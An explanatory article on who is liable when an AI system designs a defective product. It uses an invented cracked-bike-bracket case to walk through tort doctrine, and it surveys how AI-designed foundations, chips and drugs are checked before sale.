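# Liability for defective products designed by AI

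## From an AI-made design to a claim for damages

Product liability law determines when a company must pay for harm caused by a product it makes or sells. It covers injury and property damage, whether the victim is the buyer or someone else. In the United States, courts made claims much easier to win from the 1960s onward, and from the 1980s many state legislatures limited what an injured person could recover, according to the Congressional Research Service's legal overview *Products Liability* (2014).

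Those rules were developed for products that people designed. Firms now give part of the work to AI systems, which propose the shape of a metal part, a molecule to try as a drug or the layout of a circuit. When such a design is dangerous, the loss may fall on the company that built the AI system, the firm that used it and sold the product, the engineer who approved the design, or the person who got hurt. Lawyers mostly ask who pays the injured person. It is a separate question whether the prospect of paying makes anyone check the design before the product goes on sale, because a rule can settle who pays without improving the checking.

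### The bracket

In this invented case, a cargo bike company wants a lighter fork bracket, a metal piece that helps hold the front fork in place. It gives the job to an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on its own. The agent trims the old shape and simulates a static load, one steady push equal to the heaviest cargo. The new bracket passes. The agent does not simulate fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under loads that repeat many thousands of times, each too small to break the metal alone. An engineer at the company opens the design, reads the agent's summary and approves the design after ten minutes. An outside machine shop then makes the brackets exactly to the drawing. Months later, one cracks on an ordinary street, and the rider falls and suffers $100,000 in losses.

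| Possible defendant | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, which built the agent | How the agent performed in general tests; nothing about this bracket | The agent's training and default checks; the instructions and warnings to customers |
| Deploying firm, the bike maker | How heavily riders load the bikes, and on what streets | The request to the agent, physical testing, the time for review, the decision to sell |
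| Reviewing engineer, an employee of the bike maker | That metal parts fatigue; that the summary covered only a static load | The approval |
| Parts supplier, the machine shop | The drawing and the metal | The machining, but not the shape |

No one in the table knew all the relevant facts, although the engineer came close. The law article *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) describes current tort law on AI as depending on how much control the user has over the output and how well the developer can foresee the system's uses and harms. If either is clear, courts can usually find someone responsible. Here the user is the bike maker, which had a high degree of control because it set the task and could have rejected the result.

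In *Liability for AI Agents*, an economic analysis of tort law, Herbosch (2025) proposes that the law should hold a firm that uses an agent more responsible the more it knows about the agent's limits, which would give developers a reason to explain those limits. Under this proposal, the bike maker's responsibility would depend heavily on whether the developer had told it that the agent does not check for fatigue unless asked.

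### Contract, negligence and strict liability

A claim in contract rests on a promise. The bike maker has contracts with the model developer and the machine shop. The rider has at most a contract with the store that sold the bike, and a rider who borrowed it has none. Tort law allows claims between parties that have never dealt with each other. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to a person or property. A company owes a duty of reasonable care "to everyone foreseeably put at risk by its activities", according to the legal publication Lawfare.

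Contracts still matter a great deal between the companies. Autodesk's *2023 Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) prohibited the design-software company's customers from using its products for any "inherently dangerous application", including any part that could cause death or personal injury. Read literally, that covers a large share of the parts on a bicycle. Such a term binds the customer who accepted it but doesn't stop the rider from suing. If the bike maker later asks the vendor to contribute to the damages, the vendor can cite the term in its defence.

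Most tort claims allege negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. The rider must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. The rider would argue that a reasonable bike maker tests a load-bearing bracket for fatigue. An engineer must act as a reasonably prudent practitioner in the same field would, and *The Engineer's Dilemma* (2025), a review of machine learning in construction, finds that using a model for the analysis does not lower that standard. A licensed engineer also has professional duties such as responsible charge, which means direct control over the work that the engineer seals. Negligence is harder to prove against the model developer, because the developer holds the evidence of how it trained and tested the agent. To ease that burden, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*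 that a case should go to a jury, even without further proof of carelessness, where a model plainly falls short of what people may legitimately expect of it.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Its classic American statement is section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, endorsed in 1965. Restatements summarize judge-made law, and courts are free to adopt them. The vast majority of states adopted section 402A, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open casebook. Under that section, a commercial seller of a dangerously defective product is liable even if it "has exercised all possible care" and even if the injured person never bought anything from it. Courts have justified the rule partly by reasoning that a business can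 usually absorb or insure the loss better than the injured person can.

So the rider who sues the bike maker in strict liability has to show that a commercial seller sold the bracket, that the bracket was already defective when it was sold, and that the defect caused the injury. The rider does not have to show that the ten-minute review was too short. In Canada, by contrast, a claimant must still prove negligence, according to *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?*, an overview by the Canadian law firm Torys.

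### Defects and causes

Everything in a strict liability claim then hangs on the word "defective". The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability divides defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as an air pocket in the metal of one bracket.
- A design defect lies in the plan, so every unit has it. The claimant must point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and many courts weigh the two designs with a risk-utility test, which compares the harm a safer design would prevent with what it would cost.
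- A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings, for example a notice to replace the bracket after a set distance.

A Texas case that CALI reprints shows why it matters whether a defect is classed as a manufacturing defect. Tiburicio Ledesma crashed a Ford pickup with about 4,100 miles on it and blamed a rear axle assembly that had come apart. Ford answered that the crash broke the axle. The jury found a manufacturing defect by eleven to one and awarded Ledesma $215,380. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jurors that a manufacturing defect must be a deviation from the maker's specifications or planned output. The court also held that a failure alone does not prove a defect; the plaintiff must identify the specific fault and rule out other causes.

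Under that definition, the cracked bracket has no manufacturing defect, because the machine shop followed the drawing and every bracket it delivered has the same weakness. The rider's claim is therefore about the design, as most claims will be when an AI system made the mistake and the factory did its job. Liability for design defects is less strict than liability for manufacturing defects, since asking whether a reasonable alternative existed is close to asking whether the designer chose reasonably. The rider can point to an obvious alternative, the older, heavier bracket that the bike maker used to sell.

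The machine shop may be liable because it sold a part that cracked. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has special rules for component parts, so the shop's liability may differ from the bike maker's.

Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the breach or defect, and that the link between them was direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have anticipated the injury. A careless person can escape liability under the "but for" test. Suppose the bike maker owned no fatigue software, and the engineer who approved the bracket after ten minutes would also have approved it after two hours. The hasty review then made no difference, and attention shifts to whoever decided that the company could do without the software.

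AI can make such what-if questions harder to answer. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, published one on harm from AI. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce's view is that an opaque system may leave a court unable to establish what would otherwise have happened. The bracket is an easier case, because an expert can run the missing simulation and see whether it predicts the crack.

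The taskforce thought developers of narrowly targeted applications were more exposed to liability than developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which others build, because a general model has so many possible uses that a particular harm is harder to foresee. A company that sells an agent for designing load-bearing parts would struggle to argue that a fatigue crack was unforeseeable, while a company whose general model the bike maker used for that job would have a stronger case.

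### Why the rider cannot sue the agent

The agent that left out the fatigue check cannot be sued, though an ordinary person might well blame it. A defendant has to be a legal person, which means either a human being or an entity, such as a company, that the law allows to sue and be sued. An AI system is neither. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI system cannot bear legal fault or compensate anyone. Responsibility therefore has to be traced to a human or a company.

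Legislators could change this. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum said on KMUW (2026) that the law might recognise AI systems as limited-purpose legal persons able to sue, be sued and write checks, and that it "could happen tomorrow if someone wanted it to." But Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny AI legal personhood, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. Its sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Tony Rost, who describes these measures in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), thinks the laws are too categorical, mainly because they have no expiry date and no provision for new science, but accepts the concern about liability. That concern is reasonable, because companies could shift liability to an AI that has legal personhood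 but no money, leaving an injured rider without compensation.

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (2026), in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill behind the statute, explains that AI can behave in ways that developers and users did not foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules that rely on foreseeability and blame. The statute leaves those rules in place, so the bike maker could still argue that the injury was unforeseeable, that the bracket did not cause it, or that the developer or the rider was partly at fault.

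A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without a statute. It required an airline to honour incorrect information about company policy that its website's chatbot had given a customer. According to Torys, the tribunal reasoned that a company must take reasonable care over the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

### Who answers for whom, and for how much

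Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for torts that its employees commit within the scope of their work. If the engineer's quick approval was negligent, the bike maker is liable for it. The engineer remains liable in principle, but a claimant has little reason to pursue one person's savings when the company has insurance.

SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system as such, because the system cannot itself commit a legal wrong, although employers may be liable for staff who use AI negligently. On that view, a claimant suing in negligence over the missing fatigue check must show that a person was careless in choosing the agent, briefing it or reviewing its output.

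When there are several defendants, a court must divide the damages among them. Suppose a jury puts 70 percent of the fault on the bike maker, 20 percent on the model developer and 10 percent on the rider, who had overloaded the bike. Nguyen and colleagues set out the American rules, which differ from state to state. Comparative negligence reduces the $100,000 in damages by the rider's 10 percent share, to $90,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, any fault by the rider reduces the award to zero. States that compromise between the two rules commonly bar recovery once the rider's share of the fault reaches 50 or 51 percent.

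The next rule determines who bears the risk that a defendant can't pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own portion, $70,000 for the bike maker and $20,000 for the developer. If the bike maker is bankrupt, the rider collects only the developer's $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the rider may collect the full $90,000 from either defendant, so the developer pays it all and has a $70,000 claim against the bankrupt bike maker. Some states apply the joint rule only to a defendant with most of the fault, so the developer would owe only $20,000 there.

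Such a claim, by a defendant that has paid more than its share, is called a claim for contribution. Companies can also agree beforehand to an indemnity, in which one promises to cover the other's losses, or to a cap on what either can claim. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to divide their risk mostly by contract, and the taskforce reached the same view of English supply chains.

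Bargaining power then matters as much as fault. The law firm A&O Shearman describes a "squeezed middle" of businesses that are liable to those below them in the supply chain but cannot pass the loss up to the model's developer. A small bike maker that accepted a large developer's standard terms is likely to be in that position. The rider may be paid in full without any contribution from the company that built the agent.

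### Paying and checking

The Congressional Research Service lists compensation, deterrence and punishment as separate purposes of tort law. A liability system can easily achieve one of the first two without the other. An insurer might pay the rider within a month but charge the same premium to firms that test for fatigue and firms that do not. The payment then compensates the rider but gives the bike maker little reason to change its design reviews. Conversely, a manufacturer might test with great care, still miss one bad design, and owe the injured person nothing in a country that requires proof of negligence.

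It is also the company that pays the damages, not the engineer who checks the design. The engineer spent ten minutes on the bracket, perhaps because forty other designs were waiting. A damages award leads to better checks only if managers respond by giving the engineer more time, better software or the authority to delay a launch. They may instead just add a signature box to the form.

Ramakrishnan warns that liability gives the developers of the most advanced AI systems a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their own models, and concludes that regulation in advance is also necessary. The argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of what developers do, but the bracket case illustrates it. If a developer measures how often its agent omits fatigue, the rider's lawyer could request the results. The bike maker has the same problem with its review log, because a log that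 would help it find hasty approvals would also help the rider prove one.

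## What AI design systems do today and how their designs are checked

The design systems that research groups and companies demonstrated in 2026 do far more testing than the agent in the bracket example, which ran one simulation and stopped. Without human help, some turn a short written request into a finished design and correct their own mistakes. People still write the request and decide what to do with the result. How many of the remaining errors they can find before a sale depends heavily on whether the product is a steel structure, a circuit or a drug.

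### Parts

A floating wind turbine stands on a steel foundation moored in deep water, where wind and waves load it for decades. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, describe a system that designed such a foundation for a 20-megawatt turbine. They call it The AI Engineer. A language model directs the work but leaves the physics to conventional engineering software. The process runs in four phases:

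1. The language model turns the owner's wishes, the sea conditions and the applicable rules into a structured specification.
2. An optimisation program removes material that carries little load and puts material back where stress is high. A finite-element solver, which divides a shape into small pieces and calculates the forces in each, supplies the stresses. The system then scales the shape up to 20 megawatts, and another optimiser adjusts the dimensions, testing the versions in simulated wind and waves.
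3. The system produces drawings and a design report.
4. A scoring program, the Automated Reviewer, grades the design and decides whether the search can end.

If a solver crashes or the structure exceeds a limit on strength, fatigue or resonance, the system picks a correction from a predefined set and reruns the phase. No person has to intervene, although Yu and colleagues spent about three person-months setting up the tools and the scoring.

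The AI-made foundation needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, compared with 278 for TuQiang, a 20-megawatt design that took more than 200 researchers and engineers two years. This saves 450 tonnes of steel for the whole foundation, or 8.1 percent, and the cost per kilowatt fell by the same percentage. In simulation, the structure stayed within its limits under both normal operation and an extreme sea state. It also passed a fatigue check, which the bracket never got. The calculation assumed a 25-year life with a safety factor of three, so the steel should last 75 years on paper.

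The Automated Reviewer's score is only a limited check on safety. Steel use and cost make up 55 percent of the score, and fatigue life makes up 15 percent. A design needs 85 points out of 100 overall and at least 60 in each category, so one with a fatigue score of 60 could still pass if its other scores averaged about 90. The system separately requires that the design violate none of the physical limits, which protects safety more than the score does.

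The team then sent its highest-scoring design to the China Classification Society, a body that certifies ships and offshore structures. The society's experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the design basis and stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme conditions. After these exchanges and some refinements to the design, the society granted approval in principle. This means the concept meets the relevant code and can go on to detailed design, but it doesn't permit construction.

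Yu and colleagues say the certificate shows that their internal score predicts professional judgment, but the evidence is thin because they submitted only one design. It scored 91, so nobody knows whether the society would also have approved a design that scored 70. They also report a rank correlation of 0.717 between the Automated Reviewer's scores for 11 existing projects and scores based on classification rules, but the team did both sets of scoring itself.

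This kind of simulation catches overloads, resonance and fatigue if somebody has specified the right loads. The impact of breaking waves is harder to simulate, and Yu and colleagues say that it ultimately requires tests in a wave basin or an extremely large amount of computation. Without a full-scale prototype, they would not claim that the foundation can survive a typhoon. Their system also produces no weld maps or inspection schedules, which is a significant gap because fatigue cracks in steel structures often start at welds. People still have to do all the detailed design.

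The team argues that the engineer who submits a design should keep "ultimate accountability" for it, and that the AI should be treated as a computational collaborator. To support the engineer, the system logs every step and stores a digital fingerprint of each file. When the society questioned some of the numbers, the team used these records to find the calculations behind them. Such a log would also help a court work out what caused a failure, though it would not give the engineer more time to review the design.

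A simulation can also give a reassuring result that is not well supported. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, tested a way to handle this on a segment of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. Tan divided the structural analysis into 17 units of work and fixed the rules for accepting each result before the run. An AI system wrote the program that generates the spar's shape, and the shape passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked good, but a finite-element result depends on how finely the software divides the shape, and engineers normally refine the division until the answer stops changing. There was not enough evidence that it had stopped changing, so the stress criteria did not pass, as they would have in a less careful workflow, and went to an engineer to judge, as the rules required.

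Tan also distinguishes between whether a checking program applies its rule correctly and whether the rule captures what the product has to do. The bracket's static simulation may have been accurate, but it applied the wrong rule, so the same bracket would also have passed a more precise version.

### Circuits

Circuits are easier to test than steel structures in that a simulator can run a digital design before anyone manufactures it and compare every output with the right answer. Chip companies have a strong reason to do this, because sending a design to the factory can cost tens of millions of dollars each time. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) notes that estimates often put testing at more than half the total cost of developing a chip.

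The company Verkor built an AI agent called Design Conductor and gave it a 219-word description of a small processor. Within twelve hours, the agent had produced complete layouts, the files that specify where every piece of the circuit goes when a factory makes the chip. The best version ran at 1.48 gigahertz in the timing analysis, below the 1.6 gigahertz target in the description, and performed about as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011. Nobody manufactured the processor, and its layout used ASAP7, a research design kit that does not correspond to any factory's production process.

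The agent began with a written proposal, and another instance of the AI reviewed parts of it. The reviewer traced seven scenarios for the multiplier by hand, cycle by cycle, and approved the design "with minor concerns". The agent then wrote each module and its tests. Once the modules worked, it ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared the results with those of Spike, an established simulator that defines correct behavior for this type of processor.

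One comparison exposed a serious bug when the third value that the processor stored went into register 5 instead of register 2. The agent searched the recorded signals and found that the processor had jumped to a new place in the program but still executed an instruction it should have skipped. The agent then worked out a repair and tested again. It could catch the bug because it was checking the processor against a reference it had not written. If the agent had made up the expected answers itself, it might have made the same mistake in them.

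Krishna and colleagues think that experienced chip architects will still need to guide the system. The underlying models sometimes treated the hardware description as if it were ordinary software, in which one line runs after another. Their results also depended heavily on the wording of the request, and the agent sometimes produced a significantly worse processor when the request left out a target number of clock cycles per instruction. The bike maker's agent had the same weakness with fatigue.

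The models' training data may have included public designs for this type of processor, which would have made the task easier. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges this and describes a harder project, in which a newer version of the agent built an accelerator for running AI models in 80 hours. People outside specialised companies are also starting to design circuits this way. Hsu, in *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, took a similar processor to a finished layout using one workstation and a consumer AI subscription. A firm that sells AI-designed circuits could therefore be one person with no testing department.

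Architect Labs, a start-up in California, went further in removing people from the process. In August 2026 it announced that two human architects had written the specification for Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models in robots and drones, and that its AI system had done the rest in under two weeks, including the circuit, tests, formal proofs and firmware. The company's paper, *Redwood* (2026), describes this as "no human intervention below the specification". Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to behave like another circuit. The company says Redwood delivers 3.4 times the performance per watt of an Nvidia board, but Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, points out that this compares the board's measured performance with Redwood's projected performance as a manufactured chip.

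Architect Labs reports that its tests reached more than 95 percent coverage and that the first version it moved to the FPGA had no bugs. Coverage measures how much of the design's code the tests ran and how many of the listed situations they included. High coverage is weak evidence that the tests' expected answers were right, and the score doesn't drop when the tests miss a situation that nobody listed.

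The AI system that wrote the circuit also wrote its tests, so one misreading of the specification could affect both. Commercial testing tools and trials on real hardware reduce that risk. Using a different AI model for the tests would help less than expected, because models tend to make similar mistakes. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors. Errors were highly correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even those built by different companies. Verification, meaning a check independent and thorough enough to catch a design's errors, needs a source of correct answers outside the system that made the design.

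Errors that appear only with unusual inputs are the most likely to survive testing. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a paper on a self-improving research agent, gives an example. The agent's circuit matched the reference model bit for bit on random inputs and on extreme ones, such as all zeros. But the circuit works only if the device feeding it loads each block of numbers in exactly eight clock cycles. The test program always used that timing, so the tests could not show what happens with any other. The agent had recorded this assumption in its notebook. A manufacturer that bought the circuit without reading the notebook could build it into a product that loads the numbers differently, and the original test results would not reveal the problem.

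A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but only for the properties someone has stated. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends for five weeks, directed AI agents that designed a chip and produced computer-checked proofs about it. The chip went to the factory on a production run shared with other designers. Such a proof would have covered the eight-cycle problem if its author had thought to state that loading might take longer.

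Performance can also depend on which cases the designers prepared for. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that an AI-designed processor called Frostbite achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simpler processor in tests before manufacture. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the advantage was 3.83 times. That is still a large gain, and a slower processor does not injure anyone, but a buyer should expect results in use to be closer to 3.83 times.

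Some AI-designed hardware has been built. Quilter, a company whose software lays out circuit boards, used it to design a computer with 843 components. VentureBeat reports that the computer started on the first attempt, while according to Quilter only about 10 percent of first board versions work. An engineer supplies the circuit diagram and then has to "select, review, and lightly clean up" the result, according to I-Connect007. The successful start is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the board will still work after five years of heat and vibration.

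AlphaChip, Google's system for arranging the large blocks on a chip, has the longest commercial record. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* credits it with shaping four generations of Google's AI chips and cutting that step from months to hours. Sequoia invests in the field, so its praise deserves some skepticism. AlphaChip handles only one step of chip design, and engineers test the chip afterwards as they would any other.

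### Drugs

A high failure rate in drug design does not harm patients, because the failed designs never leave the laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes experiments in which a general-purpose model designed small proteins meant to attach to a chosen target. Many drugs begin to work by attaching, or binding, to a target.

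The researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and marked where the new protein should attach. The model wrote code to design suitable shapes. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose candidates, and a partner company, Onava, made 322 of them. Thirty-five (10.9 percent) showed signs of binding. *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, by the Taiwanese journalist 羅 (2026), lists these by target: 18 for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. The model usually did better when it only had to write new sequences for existing proteins, although the results varied, with 75 of 88 designs binding for one target and 8 of 59 for another.

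Those numbers show a drug company that the method is worth using, but not that any of the 35 proteins is a drug. As 羅 notes, the experiments measured only binding. Nobody has yet established whether the proteins avoid other targets, remain stable or have the intended biological effect, let alone whether they are safe and effective as treatments.

Rentosertib is much further along in development. Insilico Medicine used AI to select a target, an enzyme called TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually builds up in the lungs. In a Phase 2 trial that the company's team published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group with the highest daily dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Some patients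 stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. Phase 3, the stage of large trials that normally precedes approval, began in September 2026.

People made the molecule, tested it and treated the patients, so AI replaced a much smaller part of the work here than it did for Redwood. The trials would have been the same if a chemist had thought of the molecule. They detect drugs that don't work and common side effects.

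Clinical trials can miss rare side effects. If a harmful reaction affects a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that a trial with *n* patients has no case at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, so after a trial with no cases, one can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Tan gives this limit for engineering tests that run without a failure, and it applies equally to patients. Of the 71 people in the rentosertib trial, 54 took the drug. A reaction that none of them had could still affect about one patient in 18. If 1,000 people take a drug and none has the reaction, the limit falls to about one in 333. A trial would need some 30,000 people taking the drug to have a good chance of revealing a reaction that affects one in 10,000. Some side effects are therefore discovered only after a drug is on sale, and the law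 determines how far official approval then protects the manufacturer.

### Proof about the tool or proof about the output

Aircraft and car manufacturers have used software tools to write and test other software since long before language models existed. A faulty tool can put an error into a braking system or fail to detect one, so their standards call for tool qualification, a formal process for showing that a tool is reliable enough for a particular job.

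In aviation, the standard for qualifying tools is DO-330. Tan explains that the level of proof required depends on how the tool could affect the software and how critical that software is. The strictest of the five levels applies to tools that generate code for the most critical functions, because their mistakes could go straight into the aircraft. A tool that only looks for errors usually needs less proof, because it can miss an error but can't create one. A company must qualify a tool only if it uses the tool to drop or reduce a step without verifying everything the tool produces.

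The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, is based on similar reasoning. A company has to assess whether a fault in the tool could introduce a safety-relevant error or leave one undetected. It then assesses how likely its other procedures are to prevent or catch that error. If it has good reason to be highly confident in those procedures, the tool falls into the lowest of three categories and needs no qualification.

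These standards cover software and electronics, but their principle also applies well to bicycle brackets. A company can use a design tool without proving it reliable if it checks the output thoroughly. If it wants to save money by checking less, it has to produce evidence that the tool is reliable. The bike maker didn't thoroughly check the bracket design or produce evidence that the tool was reliable.

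For AI agents, checking the output is more realistic. An agent based on a language model can work differently each time it runs, even with the same request, and its developer may replace the model every few months. For any design that goes to a regulator, Yu and colleagues recommend several runs with different random starting points and fixed versions of all the tools, which makes a result easier to reproduce. Tan warns, though, that a reproducible result can still be wrong, and that a recorded human approval doesn't show that a design is correct. An approval after ten minutes should therefore not count as a full check of the output, even if the company's procedure calls it one.

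### Failure rates in use

The developers of these systems have reported success with one foundation, a few processors and one working computer. An estimate of how often AI-made designs fail would also require data on how many designs each system produced, how many reached customers and what happened over the following years. None of the demonstrations provides this data, and most of the products don't yet exist in the form that a customer would buy.

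There is also no good comparison figure for human designers. The closest is an estimate that 10 percent of first board versions work, but it comes from Quilter, which sells an alternative to human design.

Better AI design systems may not make products safer. In *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) expect human oversight to decline as AI systems make fewer errors, so that each remaining error is more likely to get through. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, would add to the problem. As an invented example, suppose an agent produces 10 dangerous designs in every 1,000 and reviewers catch nine, so one goes on sale. If a better agent produces only four, but the reviewers have relaxed and catch half, two go on sale. Göpfert and colleagues did not measure this effect. Their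 argument draws partly on studies in which programmers with AI tools were overconfident about the security of their code. Experiments are needed to show whether engineers who review physical designs behave the same way.

They also expect AI systems to miss requirements that seem too obvious to write down, such as that a bracket must not crack after a year. They worry that accountability will weaken when many people contribute to a design, when firms come to regard bugs as inevitable, and when it becomes normal to blame the computer. They propose sensible remedies, including human oversight, clear accountability and designs that people can understand, but they also predict that human oversight will decline.

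Experience with products on sale would eventually help, but more slowly than one might expect from the number sold. By the 3/*n* rule, the bike maker would need about 30,000 brackets to last their full service life without a failure before it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 will crack. That result would apply only to that bracket design, under the conditions in which those customers ride. Because all 30,000 brackets share a single design, they count as one trial of the agent that produced it. To learn how often the agent makes dangerous designs, someone would have to follow hundreds or thousands of different designs from the same version of the agent. By the time slow failures such as fatigue appeared, the developer would probably have replaced that version several times.

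## US law on defective designs and who answers for them

The rider's claim against the bike maker is fairly ordinary, and it is little defense that an AI agent designed the bracket. The bike maker sold a metal part, which is a product under any definition, and American courts in a design-defect case examine the part, regardless of who or what designed it. A claim against the model developer is harder because a court must first decide whether a design agent counts as a product. Different rules can apply to other AI-made designs. Drugs have special rules, and if a defective circuit damages only its buyer's business, the buyer's claim is usually in contract.

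### When a design is defective

Under section 2(b) of the American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, the rider must show that the foreseeable risks "could have been reduced or avoided by the adoption of a reasonable alternative design" (quoted in *Alternative Approaches To Alternative Design*), and that the bracket was not reasonably safe without that change. *Restatement Third, Torts*, a commentary on the text, calls this by far the most controversial provision, because in most cases the injured person has to prove that a safer design was available at the time of sale.

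Courts decide whether an alternative design was reasonable by weighing risk against utility. This resembles the formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a negligence case about a barge. Under that formula, leaving out a precaution is careless when *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of a loss without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that the drafters of the 1998 text freely admitted they were moving back toward Hand's formula. For a safer design that lowers the probability from *P₁* to *P₂*, the comparison becomes *B* < (*P₁* − *P₂*) × *L*.

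Suppose a slightly thicker bracket costs $3 more. The thin bracket fails and injures someone in 1 out of 2,000 cases over the life of the bike, and the thicker one does so in 1 out of 50,000. The average injury costs $40,000.

- The thin bracket causes $40,000 ÷ 2,000 = $20.00 of expected harm per bike.
- The thicker bracket causes $40,000 ÷ 50,000 = $0.80.
- The fix therefore avoids $19.20 of harm for $3.

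On these figures the thin bracket is defective. Over 10,000 bikes, the bike maker saved $30,000 and could expect about five injuries, nearly all of them avoidable. The calculation uses the average injury, so this rider's $100,000 loss doesn't affect it, although a rider who wins can recover the full loss.

The cost of the fix includes anything the customer gives up, as well as the $3. If buyers value the thin bracket's lower weight at $5, the fix costs $8, which is still well below $19.20. The failure rate matters more. If the bike maker's expert persuades the jury that the thin bracket fails in only 1 case out of 20,000, the fix avoids just $1.20 of harm and the rider loses. For a $3 fix, the break-even failure rate is about 1 in 10,500. One cracked bracket isn't enough to establish whether the design's failure rate is above or below that, so both experts would have to rely on the kind of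 fatigue analysis that the agent left out.

The outcome also depends on what the court weighs. Clune notes that some courts have compared the costs and benefits of the particular safety feature, while others have balanced the whole product's benefits against its risks. A bracket worth $60 to the customer that causes $20 of expected harm passes the second test, even though a $3 change would have removed almost all of the harm. The first test is much better at revealing that someone skipped a cheap check.

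### What ordinary riders expect

The main alternative to the risk-utility test is the consumer-expectations test, which comes from section 402A of the older restatement. *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a model jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, gives the state's version, under which a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would have expected. The rider doesn't need to present an alternative design or failure rates. The test covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a rider who overloaded a cargo bike could still win, though the jury might reduce the award.

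The Supreme Court of California adopted the consumer expectations test in 1978 alongside a risk-benefit test and let claimants use either. In 1994 it limited the consumer expectations test to cases in which everyday experience is enough to show that a design fell below minimum safety. The test can still apply to a complicated product if it fails badly enough. Where the test applies, the manufacturer may not defend the design with expert evidence that its benefits outweighed its risks. The test probably applies to a bicycle bracket that cracks on an ordinary street, because anyone who rides a bike expects the front fork to stay attached. It probably doesn't apply to the moorings of a floating wind turbine, because few people have any expectations about them.

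Clune surveyed the 50 states and the District of Columbia in 2024. Most of them fell into four groups, and the other 19 used variations.

| Test | Where | What the rider would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-utility, with an alternative design required | 16 jurisdictions, including Michigan, Ohio and Texas | A feasible, safer bracket was worth its cost |
| Consumer expectations | Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska, Nevada, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Vermont | The bracket was less safe than ordinary riders expect |
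| Either test, at the claimant's choice | Alaska, Hawaii, Pennsylvania, Tennessee, Washington | Either of the above |
| Either test, but risk-utility alone in complex cases | Arizona, California, Colorado, Florida | Either, unless jurors would need experts to know what to expect |

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, writes that courts have not widely adopted the alternative-design requirement, although most use some form of risk-utility test. Clune's survey suggests the requirement is more common. North Carolina requires an alternative design for every product except firearms, Wyoming includes the requirement in its jury instructions, and five more states require an alternative but then instruct the jury on consumer expectations. With the 16 in the table, that makes 23 of 51 jurisdictions.

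The choice of test probably affects the rider's evidence less than the table implies. Clune cites a survey of the states that use only the consumer expectations test, which found that claimants almost always offered an alternative design even though they did not need one. In Illinois, once either side introduces evidence of an alternative design, the jury hears only the risk-utility instruction.

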